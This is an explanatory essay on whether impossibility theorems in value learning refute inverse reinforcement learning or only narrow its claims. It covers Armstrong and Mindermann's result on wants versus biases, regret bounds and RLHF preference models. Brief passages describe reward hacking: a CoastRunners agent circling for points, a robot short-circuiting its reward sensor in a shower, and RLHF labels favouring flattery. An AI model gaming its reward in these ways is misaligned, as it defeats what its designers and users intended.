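# Do impossibility results in value learning refute a framework or only restrict its claims?

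## Learning values from behaviour, and what an impossibility theorem says

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Researchers in value learning try to infer a system's objective from evidence about people, such as what they do and which of two options they prefer, instead of writing it by hand. The oldest formal version is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a learner watches an agent act and infers the agent's objective. Researchers knew from the start that behaviour only partly determines the answer, and later impossibility results showed that this gap is harder to close than it first seemed. Each result proves that no method meeting certain conditions can reach a certain goal. Researchers mostly disagree about whether these results count against IRL itself or only against some of the promises people have made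 for it.

### Why infer an objective at all

Hand-written objectives go wrong in ways their designers don't foresee. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system that learned to maximise its score never finished the course, because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) cite this case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and expect such failures to become more frequent and more serious as systems take on work like driving cars or planning cities.

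For other tasks, the programmer cannot write down an objective at all. A good driver balances speed against comfort and safety, but few drivers could say how much of one they would trade for another. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng therefore let the learner watch an expert. They assumed the expert was maximising a weighted sum of known features, and the learner had to find the weights.

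Copying the expert is enough for some jobs, but Armstrong and Mindermann list reasons to prefer an inferred objective: the system may need to outperform the person, to work in surroundings where the person never acted, or to be intelligible to whoever has to check it. An objective is also usually much shorter to state than a full list of what to do in every situation. Joar Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* adds that a chess program that imitates strong human players may become slightly better than any one of them by combining their best play, but a program needs something to maximise if it is to invent new strategies.

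### How inverse reinforcement learning poses the task

IRL takes its picture of an agent from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system learns to collect reward. At each moment the world is in one of a set of states, and the agent picks one of a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in every state. A reward function R gives a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. The agent's return is the discounted sum

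R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

and the value of a policy is the return one expects from following it. Together these pieces make up a Markov decision process.

Suppose a dieter alone with a tin of biscuits gets a reward of 1 for eating a biscuit now and a reward of 10 for reaching a target weight in twenty days, and that eating the biscuit puts the target out of reach. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the target is worth 10 × 0.9²⁰ today, or about 1.22, so the best policy is to leave the biscuit in the tin. With the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.85, the target is worth only 0.39 today, so the best policy is to eat the biscuit.

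Regret measures what a policy costs compared with the best one available:

regret = value of the best policy − value of the policy followed,

with both values computed from the true reward function. If the dieter's discount factor is 0.9 and the dieter eats anyway, the regret is about 0.22. The measure matters for value learning because an inferred reward function can be wrong in many particulars and still lead to good actions, in which case acting on it costs nothing.

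Reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to a policy. IRL runs the other way: the learner sees a policy, or a sample of the actions it produces, and must work out the reward function behind it. To do so it needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how reward functions produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count three such models as standard. The simplest takes the agent to be optimal. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, and makes the probability of an action a in a state s proportional to

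exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and β says how reliably the agent picks the better option. A Boltzmann-rational dieter with a discount factor of 0.9 eats the biscuit about 45 per cent of the time if β is 1, and about 10 per cent of the time if β is 10. The remaining model, maximal causal entropy, describes an agent that wants reward but also likes to keep its choices as random as it can afford. Skalse and Abate motivate it with a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, since a missed connection would spoil the faster one.

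None of these models describes people realistically. People discount the future inconsistently, fear losses more than they value equal gains, and forget things. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that such departures from rationality are systematic, so a learner that treats every mistake as random noise will infer a preference from a repeated mistake. The gap between the model the learner assumes and the way behaviour arises is called misspecification, and Skalse and Abate think no realistic amount of psychology will remove it entirely.

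### The relative now used on language models

Developers of language models mostly collect people's opinions about outputs, whereas IRL uses behaviour in an environment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good human demonstrations. Then they show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. Finally, they train the language model to score well on that reward model. Comparisons are easier to use than marks out of ten because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people's numerical scores are inconsistent.

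RLHF needs a behavioural model too. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives the usual one, the Bradley-Terry model, on which the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs. A gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options to choose from. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that adjusts the language model straight from the comparisons, does without a separate reward model but still treats the comparisons as evidence of an underlying reward.

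The formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every possible answer to a prompt therefore changes none of the predicted comparisons, and even unlimited comparisons couldn't show whether it had been added. This does no harm here because the ranking of the answers stays the same. The assumption about people may do harm, however. Skalse points out that RLHF assumes people's labels directly reflect the underlying reward, apart from Boltzmann noise. A person who consistently prefers flattering answers to accurate ones would break that assumption.

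### The ambiguity known from the start

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) posed the task for an agent that behaves optimally. It called the main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. For example, even if the learner knows that the biscuit is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, any value above about 8.2 for the target weight explains why the dieter refuses the biscuit, so the refusal doesn't favour 10 over 50.

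Ng and Russell described the whole set exactly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. Write R as a list with one number per state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a holds those for an agent that takes action a everywhere. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R converts rewards into long-run values. The condition means that no single departure from the policy, in any state, leads to a better future on average. Each line of the condition is a linear inequality, so the reward functions that fit the behaviour fill a region with flat sides. The learner can compute this region, but the behaviour contains no information about which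 reward function in it is the true one.

The region always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy, including the observed one, is optimal under it. Ng and Russell got around this with heuristics that favour the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they also added a penalty that pushes most states' rewards to zero. These tie-breakers are sensible, but the evidence for preferring a simple reward function with a wide margin has to come from something other than the observed policy.

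Amin and Singh separated ambiguity that no observation can remove, which they call representational, from ambiguity that more observation can remove. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, describe the same incentives in different units, so a learner loses nothing by being unable to tell them apart.

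Amin and Singh put the zero reward function under the same heading, although it causes a more serious problem. No series of experiments can rule it out. Worse, a learner that always recognised an indifferent agent would have to misjudge some agents that do care, since an indifferent agent may happen to act just as they do. Amin and Singh therefore change the criterion for success. Their learner must recover the reward function up to a choice of units when the agent cares about something, and may give any answer when it does not.

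They call the removable part experimental and illustrate it with a maze in which an agent takes the shortest route to a square x from every other square. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square y is also mildly rewarding and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest route to x allows it. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour equally well in the original maze, but moving the walls can show which is right. If the agent then heads for y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away, the learner finds out that y has value and roughly how much compared with x.

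Amin and Singh prove that a learner that can choose any transition probabilities can determine the reward function to any desired precision, up to the choice of units. The learner first offers the agent straight choices between pairs of states, halving the candidates each time until it has found the best state and the worst. Then it offers each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The odds at that point determine where the state falls on the scale. With d states and a permitted error ε, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε).

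They admit that such control over an agent's world is unrealistic, and also study a learner that can only build walls. On ten-by-ten grids where the best square was worth 10, even the best single-maze method they tried misjudged some square by more than 5. In a related result, *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao and colleagues, 2021) shows that when agents have some built-in randomness, their behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

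Both results assume that the learner knows how the agent turns wants into actions. Amin and Singh's agent is optimal, but the dieter may well not be. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem drops this assumption, and the ambiguity it exposes may remain no matter how many environments the learner sees.

Whether leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a method for comparing the ambiguity a data source leaves with the ambiguity an application can tolerate. For the standard behavioural models, Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was inferred, but that nobody can guarantee this in a new environment. This limit matters because one reason for inferring rewards was to transfer them to new environments.

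### What an impossibility theorem contains

Physicists and philosophers of physics have long worked with impossibility results, which they call no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) describes a no-go theorem as a formal argument that a set of assumptions is incompatible with certain predictions of a theory, so we must give up at least one of the assumptions. In value learning, the assumptions usually conflict with a goal that a method is supposed to achieve.

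Ng and Russell's ambiguity is a small example of an impossibility result. The learner's goal is to identify an agent's true reward function, whatever it is, from one optimal policy in one known environment and nothing else. No method can do this under these conditions, because agents with different reward functions can show the learner the same policy, and a method must give the same answer whenever it is given the same policy.

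Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, compare the assumptions of a no-go theorem to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one combination fails, but others remain untried, and one can also choose to open a different lock. Amin and Singh did both without refuting Ng and Russell's result. They changed a condition by letting the learner see several environments, and they changed the goal by seeking the reward function only up to its units.

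Changing the goal can be a legitimate response to an impossibility theorem. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish the technical goal that a theorem rules out from the purpose people had in setting that goal, and they argue that achieving the goal is often neither necessary nor sufficient for serving the purpose. For example, someone who wants a helpful machine may set it the technical goal of recovering a person's reward function. The machine could fail to do that and still help, or succeed and be useless for some other reason. The proof doesn't establish whether the goal serves the purpose, so that has to be checked separately.

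Impossibility theorems also differ in scope. Some prove that a method fails in every case. For example, no series of experiments can rule out the zero reward function, because it fits the behaviour of every agent. Others prove only that each method fails in some case. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a regret bound of this kind, under which every policy has, for some reward function, at least half the worst possible regret. This bound rules out a guarantee that covers all reward functions, but a method could still work well for nearly everyone, because the bound doesn't establish how often the bad reward functions occur. For a system that will run once, with a great deal at stake, the missing guarantee may still be what matters most.

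The theorem's scope also depends on whether it concerns exact success or success within a tolerable error, and on whether it assumes the learner has unlimited data. A result that holds even with unlimited data is stronger in one respect, because observing more behaviour cannot overcome it.

### Frameworks, claims and the possible verdicts

A framework is a way of posing and attacking a problem, with its own objects, modelling choices and methods. The IRL framework consists of states, actions, policies and reward functions, together with the idea of fitting a reward function to behaviour through some behavioural model. A claim is a particular promise about what the framework can do, such as "enough data will reveal the person's values" or the much weaker "the learned reward will help a robot imitate this driver". According to Skalse and Abate, whether the inferred preferences are the true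 ones hardly matters for imitation, but it matters more than anything else when the goal is to find out what a person wants.

An impossibility theorem directly contradicts a claim that promises what the theorem rules out under the theorem's own conditions. Rejecting the whole framework requires an extra premise. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, makes a similar point about Bell's inequalities, the best-known no-go results in quantum physics. On his account, they constrain a certain type of description but don't forbid anything unless more is added. In value learning, the extra premise might be that the framework has no worthwhile use without the claim, or that every repair assumes the knowledge of human values that the framework was supposed to supply. Such premises can be true, and people can argue for them, but they are not part of the proof.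 Unclear concepts can also cast doubt on a framework. *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) warns that a theorem stated within a conceptually unclear framework may mislead even when the deduction is sound.

Go back to the dieter, who now eats a biscuit most afternoons while a household assistant, a piece of software that orders the groceries, keeps a record. Perhaps the dieter likes biscuits more than the prospect of losing weight. Perhaps the dieter wants to lose weight and gives in at four o'clock. Suppose a theorem shows that no method can tell these apart from the record of eating alone. One could draw at least these conclusions:

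- **Give up the framework.** The assistant's designers should stop trying to read wants out of eating. Whatever settles the question will be a judgement about the dieter that the record cannot supply, and once they have that judgement the inference adds little.
- **Narrow its claims.** The designers keep the method and promise less. The assistant predicts how many biscuits will go this week in this kitchen. Or it says what the dieter wants given an assumption that the designers state openly, for example that choices made in the shop count for more than choices made beside an open tin. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption of this sort normative, since observation alone cannot establish it.
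- **Regard the theorem as beside the point.** The assistant has to order what the dieter asks for and stop when told to. It never needed the dieter's true reward function, so a proof that it cannot have one changes nothing about how to build it.

These verdicts disagree less than they seem to. Their proponents all accept the theorem, and one person could reach different verdicts for different uses, rejecting IRL as a way to learn human values but keeping it for the study of animal behaviour, where biologists already use it. A verdict can also depend on further results. Skalse, who has worked on the theory of IRL for years, writes that if small errors in the behavioural model turn out to produce large errors in the inferred reward, "we should probably give up on IRL".

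## The theorem that simplicity cannot tell wants from biases

The ambiguity that Ng and Russell described remains even if the learner knows exactly how an agent turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann found that when the learner doesn't know this, as is usual with people, behaviour places no limit on what the person might want. The proof takes two lines, and they don't claim that it is surprising. Their main claim is that the usual remedy, preferring simple explanations to complicated ones, fails too, but they prove only some of the steps in that argument.

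### Planners and compatible pairs

The setting is a Markov decision process without a reward function, and the learner is given the transition function. A candidate reward function R assigns each state-action pair a number from −1 to 1. The person's policy π specifies one action for each state.

Armstrong and Mindermann add a planner, p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. So p(R) is what someone with planner p would do if R were what they wanted. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and weakness of will. Perfect rationality is one planner, and always doing the opposite of what is best is another. The planner replaces IRL's fixed behavioural model, and the learner has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

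A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy if

p(R) = π.

To exclude the problem of limited data, Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner the person's complete policy, π. The learner can then predict what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add no information.

The dieter example can be reduced to two states, the shop and the kitchen, and two actions, taking a biscuit and leaving it. The dieter leaves the biscuits in the shop and takes one in the kitchen. A sensible explanation is that the dieter wants to lose weight but gives in beside an open tin. This explanation pairs a reward function that gives 1 for leaving a biscuit and 0 for taking one, in both places, with a planner that picks the better action in the shop and the worse one in the kitchen. The pair is compatible because it produces exactly what the dieter does, but many other pairs do too.

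### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem's second half is that any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward function. Watching the dieter therefore rules out a few planners, such as one that always takes the biscuit, but it doesn't rule out any reward function.

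This proof relies on a rather silly planner, but the result is not so easily avoided by giving silly planners little weight. The dieter has four possible policies. Suppose there are just two candidate reward functions, one for liking biscuits and one for wanting to lose weight. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 planners. Four of them assign the observed policy to liking biscuits, and four assign it to wanting to lose weight. If a learner initially assigns equal probability to all 16 planners, whatever the dieter wants, observing the dieter's behaviour will not change its odds between the two reward functions.

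In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, the probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

which has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. They compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, unless one adds a further assumption.

Knowing how the agent works inside may not help either. In an informal post on the argument, Armstrong describes a simple agent that can press one of two buttons, B(0) and B(1). It starts by pressing B(0) over and over. Each time an outsider presses a third button, X, the agent switches to its other button. After a large number of turns, it shuts off. This is the agent's whole program, so we already know everything about how it works.

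There are still several possible accounts of what the agent wants. It may want to press B(0), with X acting like coercive brain surgery, or it may want to press B(1), with X freeing it from tiresome social obligations. Or X might change which button gives it pleasure, in which case the agent is fully rational throughout. A reader of the post asked why these accounts should be more natural than a constant reward, or a reward for pressing either button. Theorem 1 gives no reason to prefer them, since each of the other rewards also fits the agent's behavior when paired with some planner.

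### Why more environments do not help

When Amin and Singh moved the walls of their maze, the agent's new route was informative because they assumed it was the best one available. If the learner doesn't know the planner, a change of route might come from a previously hidden want or from a mistake the agent makes only in the new maze.

More mazes don't solve this, because one can treat them all as a single large world in which each state records where the agent is and which maze it is in. The agent's policy then covers every maze, and Theorem 1 still applies to it. More mazes do help if the learner can assume something about the planner, for instance that the agent makes the same kind of mistake everywhere, but it can't get that assumption from the behaviour alone.

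*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, makes the same point with probabilities. Bayes' rule says that

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data on one explanation ÷ probability of the data on the other).

If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, the fraction is always 1 and the odds never change. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory on which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity requires. No experiment could distinguish that theory from Einstein's, so choosing between them makes no difference to anyone's predictions. The choice between explanations of preferences can matter, because someone may want a machine to act on those preferences. A comment below the post gives the example of people who avoid heroin. They may not want it, or they may want it,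 as their behaviour after trying it would suggest, and be making a mistake by avoiding it. Both explanations can predict the same behaviour, but a machine built to satisfy people's wants would do very different things depending on which one it used.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob's confident play suggests that his may be stronger. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her call fits either explanation, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites.

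In real life, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. That would settle the matter for most of us, but only because we assume that someone who knows the cards will act on what she wants. We could also look at how she reasons. If she computes her odds from the cards and calls when the odds are good, she seems to want the money. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this may work, as long as the parts of her reasoning stand for what they appear to stand for. For a human brain, someone would first have to work out what the parts stand for.

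The poker example also shows that unknown beliefs cause the same difficulty as unknown biases. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares IRL with the methods economists use to infer preferences from a series of choices. It finds that neither field can recover both rewards and beliefs without strong prior assumptions, which are hard to verify. It adds that both can predict well in new conditions when those assumptions are at least roughly correct.

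### What the ignorance can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann give a lower bound on the worst-case regret of an assistant that has to act for a person without knowing which reward function is right. They take it from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which is about agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a household robot finds that it gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of error is possible, the robot can't conclude that the shower reading is false, because the shower may really be good and the reading from baking cakes may be the error. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the planner takes the place of the faulty sensor.

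The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel. An assistant that has watched the person will therefore act the same way whichever pair is true.

Let M be the most reward that any policy could expect to collect under R, let m be the least, and let V be what the assistant's policy collects. Its regret under R is M − V. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the assistant collects −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to

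(M − V) + (V − m) = M − m,

so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Now choose the R for which the gap between M and m is widest. For that R, M − m is the largest regret that any policy could suffer under any reward function. Every policy, however clever, therefore risks at least half of the worst possible regret.

The smallest case has one step and two actions. The assistant either buys biscuits or doesn't, and one of these is worth 1 and the other −1. If it picks wrongly, it gets −1 instead of 1, so the worst regret is 2. If it flips a fair coin, it gets 0 on average, and its expected regret is 1 whichever action was right. A biased coin can't guarantee a lower expected regret. If the assistant buys with probability q, its expected regret is 2 − 2q when buying is right and 2q when buying is wrong, and the larger of these is always at least 1.

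Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret near-maximal in their introduction, although the theorem they cite gives only half the maximum. Both descriptions are right, but for different assistants. An assistant that hedges can guarantee, at best, that its regret won't exceed half the maximum. One that settles on R and maximises it will get M, and if the true reward is −R, its regret is the whole gap, M − m.

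Like Theorem 1, the bound assumes that the learner knows nothing about planners. Everitt and colleagues also call their result unsurprising and treat it as a reason to state precisely how observations relate to the truth. One conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought the paper added little to the earlier theorem on this point and recommended giving more space to the argument about simplicity.

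### Three explanations that say nothing

Machine learning has other "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method does well on every conceivable problem, and researchers usually get around them by favouring simple hypotheses. The same approach looks promising here, because a planner that ignores the person's wants and happens to return exactly what the person does seems like the kind of contrived hypothesis that Occam's razor should rule out.

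Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such explanations are actually among the simplest ones. They describe three, all of which fit any policy:

- The indifferent planner returns π whatever the rewards are, and the reward function is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else.
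- The anti-greedy planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the greedy one.

The table writes these out for the dieter, along with the sensible explanation and its negation.

| Explanation | Reward in the shop (take / leave) | Reward in the kitchen (take / leave) | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Leaves in the shop and takes in the kitchen, whatever the rewards |
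| Greedy | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 | Lower reward |
| Weak-willed dieter | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Higher reward in the shop, lower in the kitchen |
| Negation of the weak-willed dieter | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 | Lower reward in the shop, higher in the kitchen |

Every row predicts that the dieter leaves the biscuits in the shop and takes one in the kitchen, but an assistant that acted on the rewards would behave differently in each case. With zero rewards, anything it did would count as success. With the greedy pair, it would conclude that the dieter already chooses perfectly and would only help them keep doing the same. With the anti-greedy pair, it would fill the basket with biscuits at the shop and keep the dieter away from them at home.

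The last row is more troubling because it is plausible. It describes someone who wants a biscuit but acts on this only at home and not in the shop, perhaps out of embarrassment. So the negation of a sensible explanation can be another sensible explanation.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program more or less has to contain them. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so an explanation of K bits gets a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ.

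A compatible pair already contains the policy π. Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair is 10,000 bits long. With an added instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, the program produces π. With further instructions to wrap π in a planner that ignores its input and to attach a reward of zero, it produces the indifferent pair. If the added instructions take 30 bits in total, the indifferent pair needs at most 10,030 bits. The other two degenerate pairs work the same way. Their reward functions only have to check whether an action is the one π would choose, and their planners only have to search a list for its largest or smallest entry.

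How many bits these instructions take depends on the programming language L. Armstrong and Mindermann consider four conversions, one from a compatible pair to each of the three degenerate pairs and one from a pair to its negation. They call a language c-reasonable if none of the four ever adds more than c bits:

K_L(converted pair) − K_L(original pair) ≤ c, for every pair and every conversion.

In a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7), because converting the simplest pair into a degenerate one adds at most c bits. A compatible pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R) also differ in complexity by at most c bits (Proposition 8), because negating a pair adds at most c bits and negating it again gives back the original.

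### How much the propositions prove

Both proofs are correct, but they don't establish that simplicity cannot tell wants from biases. If two explanations differ in complexity by c bits, the prior odds between them can be as high as 2ᶜ to 1. For the 30 bits in the example, that is about a billion to one. A learner with those odds in favour of the true reward function over its negative would have little risk of confusing the two.

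The reviewer who questioned the novelty of the regret bound also raised this problem. The submitted paper had a constant with a similar role, and the reviewer pointed out that it might be large and asked for an upper bound. The published paper doesn't give a number. It requires only that c be "intuitively low enough" and notes that the conversions are short in ordinary programming languages.

I think the more serious problem for a defender of simplicity is that the wrong explanation isn't guaranteed to be the one that needs the extra bits.

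One explanation of a dieter's behaviour is that they want to lose weight, so the reward is minus their excess weight and the planner maximises it. In the negated explanation, the dieter wants excess weight but always acts against that want, so the reward is the excess weight and the planner minimises it. A planner that minimises takes about as many bits to describe as one that maximises, so the negated explanation may be shorter by one minus sign.

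The choice of language also matters. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program. A learner using the razor would then pick the sensible pair. The propositions would still hold, but only for a c so large that they would rule out nothing of interest. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. The rigged language doesn't help the learner, though, because its designer would already have to know the sensible pair.

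### The conjecture about the sensible pair

Neither proposition shows how complex the sensible pair is compared with the others. It could be the simplest, with the degenerate pairs a few bits more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that its complexity is well above the minimum, which they state as Conjecture 9. They give mostly qualitative reasons for it, because a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem by itself.

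One reason is that human irrationality is complicated. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A planner that includes this bias has to reproduce its exact size and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine and how it varies from person to person.

This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture holds only if it is more complex than the alternatives. A person's policy is very complex, and every compatible pair has to reproduce all of it, including the anchoring. If brains contain something like wants and separate machinery for pursuing them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might have the same structure. The sensible pair would then be at or near the minimum complexity, and the degenerate pairs, which reuse that program, would be slightly more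 complex.

A better argument is that a sensible pair determines how large a mistake each action is, as well as what the person does. The degenerate pairs contain almost no information about mistakes. Under two of them the person never makes any, and under the anti-greedy one the person loses the same amount at every step. A program for the sensible pair has to produce both the policy and the size of each mistake, so it must be longer than a program for a degenerate pair unless a short program can work out those sizes from the policy.

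Armstrong and Mindermann offer evidence that no such short program exists. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a standard puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. If judgements of rationality depend on culture, personality and recent conversation, a sensible pair must contain information about the judge that isn't in the policy. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without success, which they call indicative but not a proof.

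How much this evidence supports the conjecture depends on how many bits the judgements add. Choosing one of a thousand equally short decompositions adds only about 10 bits, which might be less than c. A hundred independent yes-or-no judgements would add 100 bits, and if c were 30, the prior would favour a degenerate pair by at least 2⁷⁰ to 1. These figures are illustrative, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't estimate the real number. In the submitted version of their paper, they explicitly assumed the extra complexity, and the same reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified. Their reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the score.

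If the conjecture is false, Occam's razor may still fail to single out the sensible pair, because the alternatives are within c bits of it in complexity. If the conjecture is true by a wide margin, the razor favours the wrong answer, and a learner that relies on it will be confident in that answer.

### Other ways to favour simple explanations

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so it doesn't count the greedy planner's wasteful step of running the policy once for every available action before choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also consider measures that penalise running time, though they only sketch the proof for these. The indifferent pair is unaffected, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also remain simple if the planner can read the program for the reward function, because it can then detect that the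 program contains a copy of the policy and run that copy once.

Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help either. The greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be, and the zero reward function is as simple as a reward function can be. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture can still meet the requirement. For the dieter, it could use the indifferent explanation in the shop and the greedy one in the kitchen. In a larger world, it could divide the states in whatever proportion was needed. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that no form of simplicity seems sufficient, a judgement based on these cases rather than a theorem.

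Practical machine learning steers training towards simpler models with regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters. It doesn't use Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to arbitrary regularisation. He still thinks it suggests that regularisation would fail too.

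Later papers sometimes leave these qualifications out. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the result for the claim that simplicity biases are insufficient to recover an agent's true preferences "in general", which is a stronger claim than the propositions make. Its proposed method doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because it trains a model on behaviour in tasks with known rewards. The model therefore learns the link between wants and actions from labelled examples instead of relying on a preference for short programs.

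## The case for giving up on inferring values from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's learner is given no information about how a person turns wants into actions, but anyone designing a real system would have some. Psychologists have measured impatience and the fear of loss, and a designer could use their findings to build a behavioural model that is roughly right, then hope that the inferred reward function is roughly right too. The best case for giving up on IRL is that even a tiny error in a single number in the behavioural model can lead the learner to infer a reward function that ranks the person's options backwards.

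In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), Skalse says IRL may be a feasible way to learn what people want if the error in the inferred reward is in proportion to the error in the behavioural model. Otherwise, he would probably give up on it. He would like IRL to meet this condition because it learns from ordinary behaviour, which nobody has to label, so it could draw on far more data than RLHF. But he doesn't think anyone can avoid the condition by writing a perfect model, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would also solve the problem of how to build artificial general intelligence.

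The case for giving up rests mainly on the problems that arise when the model is slightly wrong or the environment changes. Ambiguity alone is a smaller part of it.

### Two changes that behaviour does not reveal

Skalse and Abate build their proofs on two ways to change a reward function without changing what an agent does. The older one is potential shaping. Take any function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number, and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

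R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole sequence of moves, each step subtracts what the previous step added, so the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose the dieter decides each evening whether the cupboard will have biscuits tomorrow. A day with a bare cupboard is worth 1, a day with a stocked one is worth 0, and the dieter's discount factor is 0.9. Now give the bare cupboard a potential of 1,000 and the stocked one 0.

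| Cupboard today → tomorrow | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stocked → stocked | 0 | 0 |
| Stocked → bare | 1 | 901 |
| Bare → stocked | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bare → bare | 1 | −99 |

The shaped rewards add 900 when the dieter clears out the cupboard and subtract 100 for every further day it stays bare. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing 100 a day from tomorrow onwards is equivalent to losing 100 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 900 today, so the gain and the losses cancel exactly. A dieter with either column of rewards clears out the cupboard and keeps it bare.

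The other change, redistribution over next states, alters the rewards for the possible results of an action with uncertain results, but keeps the action's average reward the same. If the dieter orders vegetables that are equally likely to arrive in the morning or the afternoon, the order might be worth 1 either way. A reward function that gives 1,001 for a morning delivery and −999 for an afternoon one has the same average, so an agent that cares about average reward acts the same under either function. Redistribution can also give any reward to a result that never happens in the observed environment.

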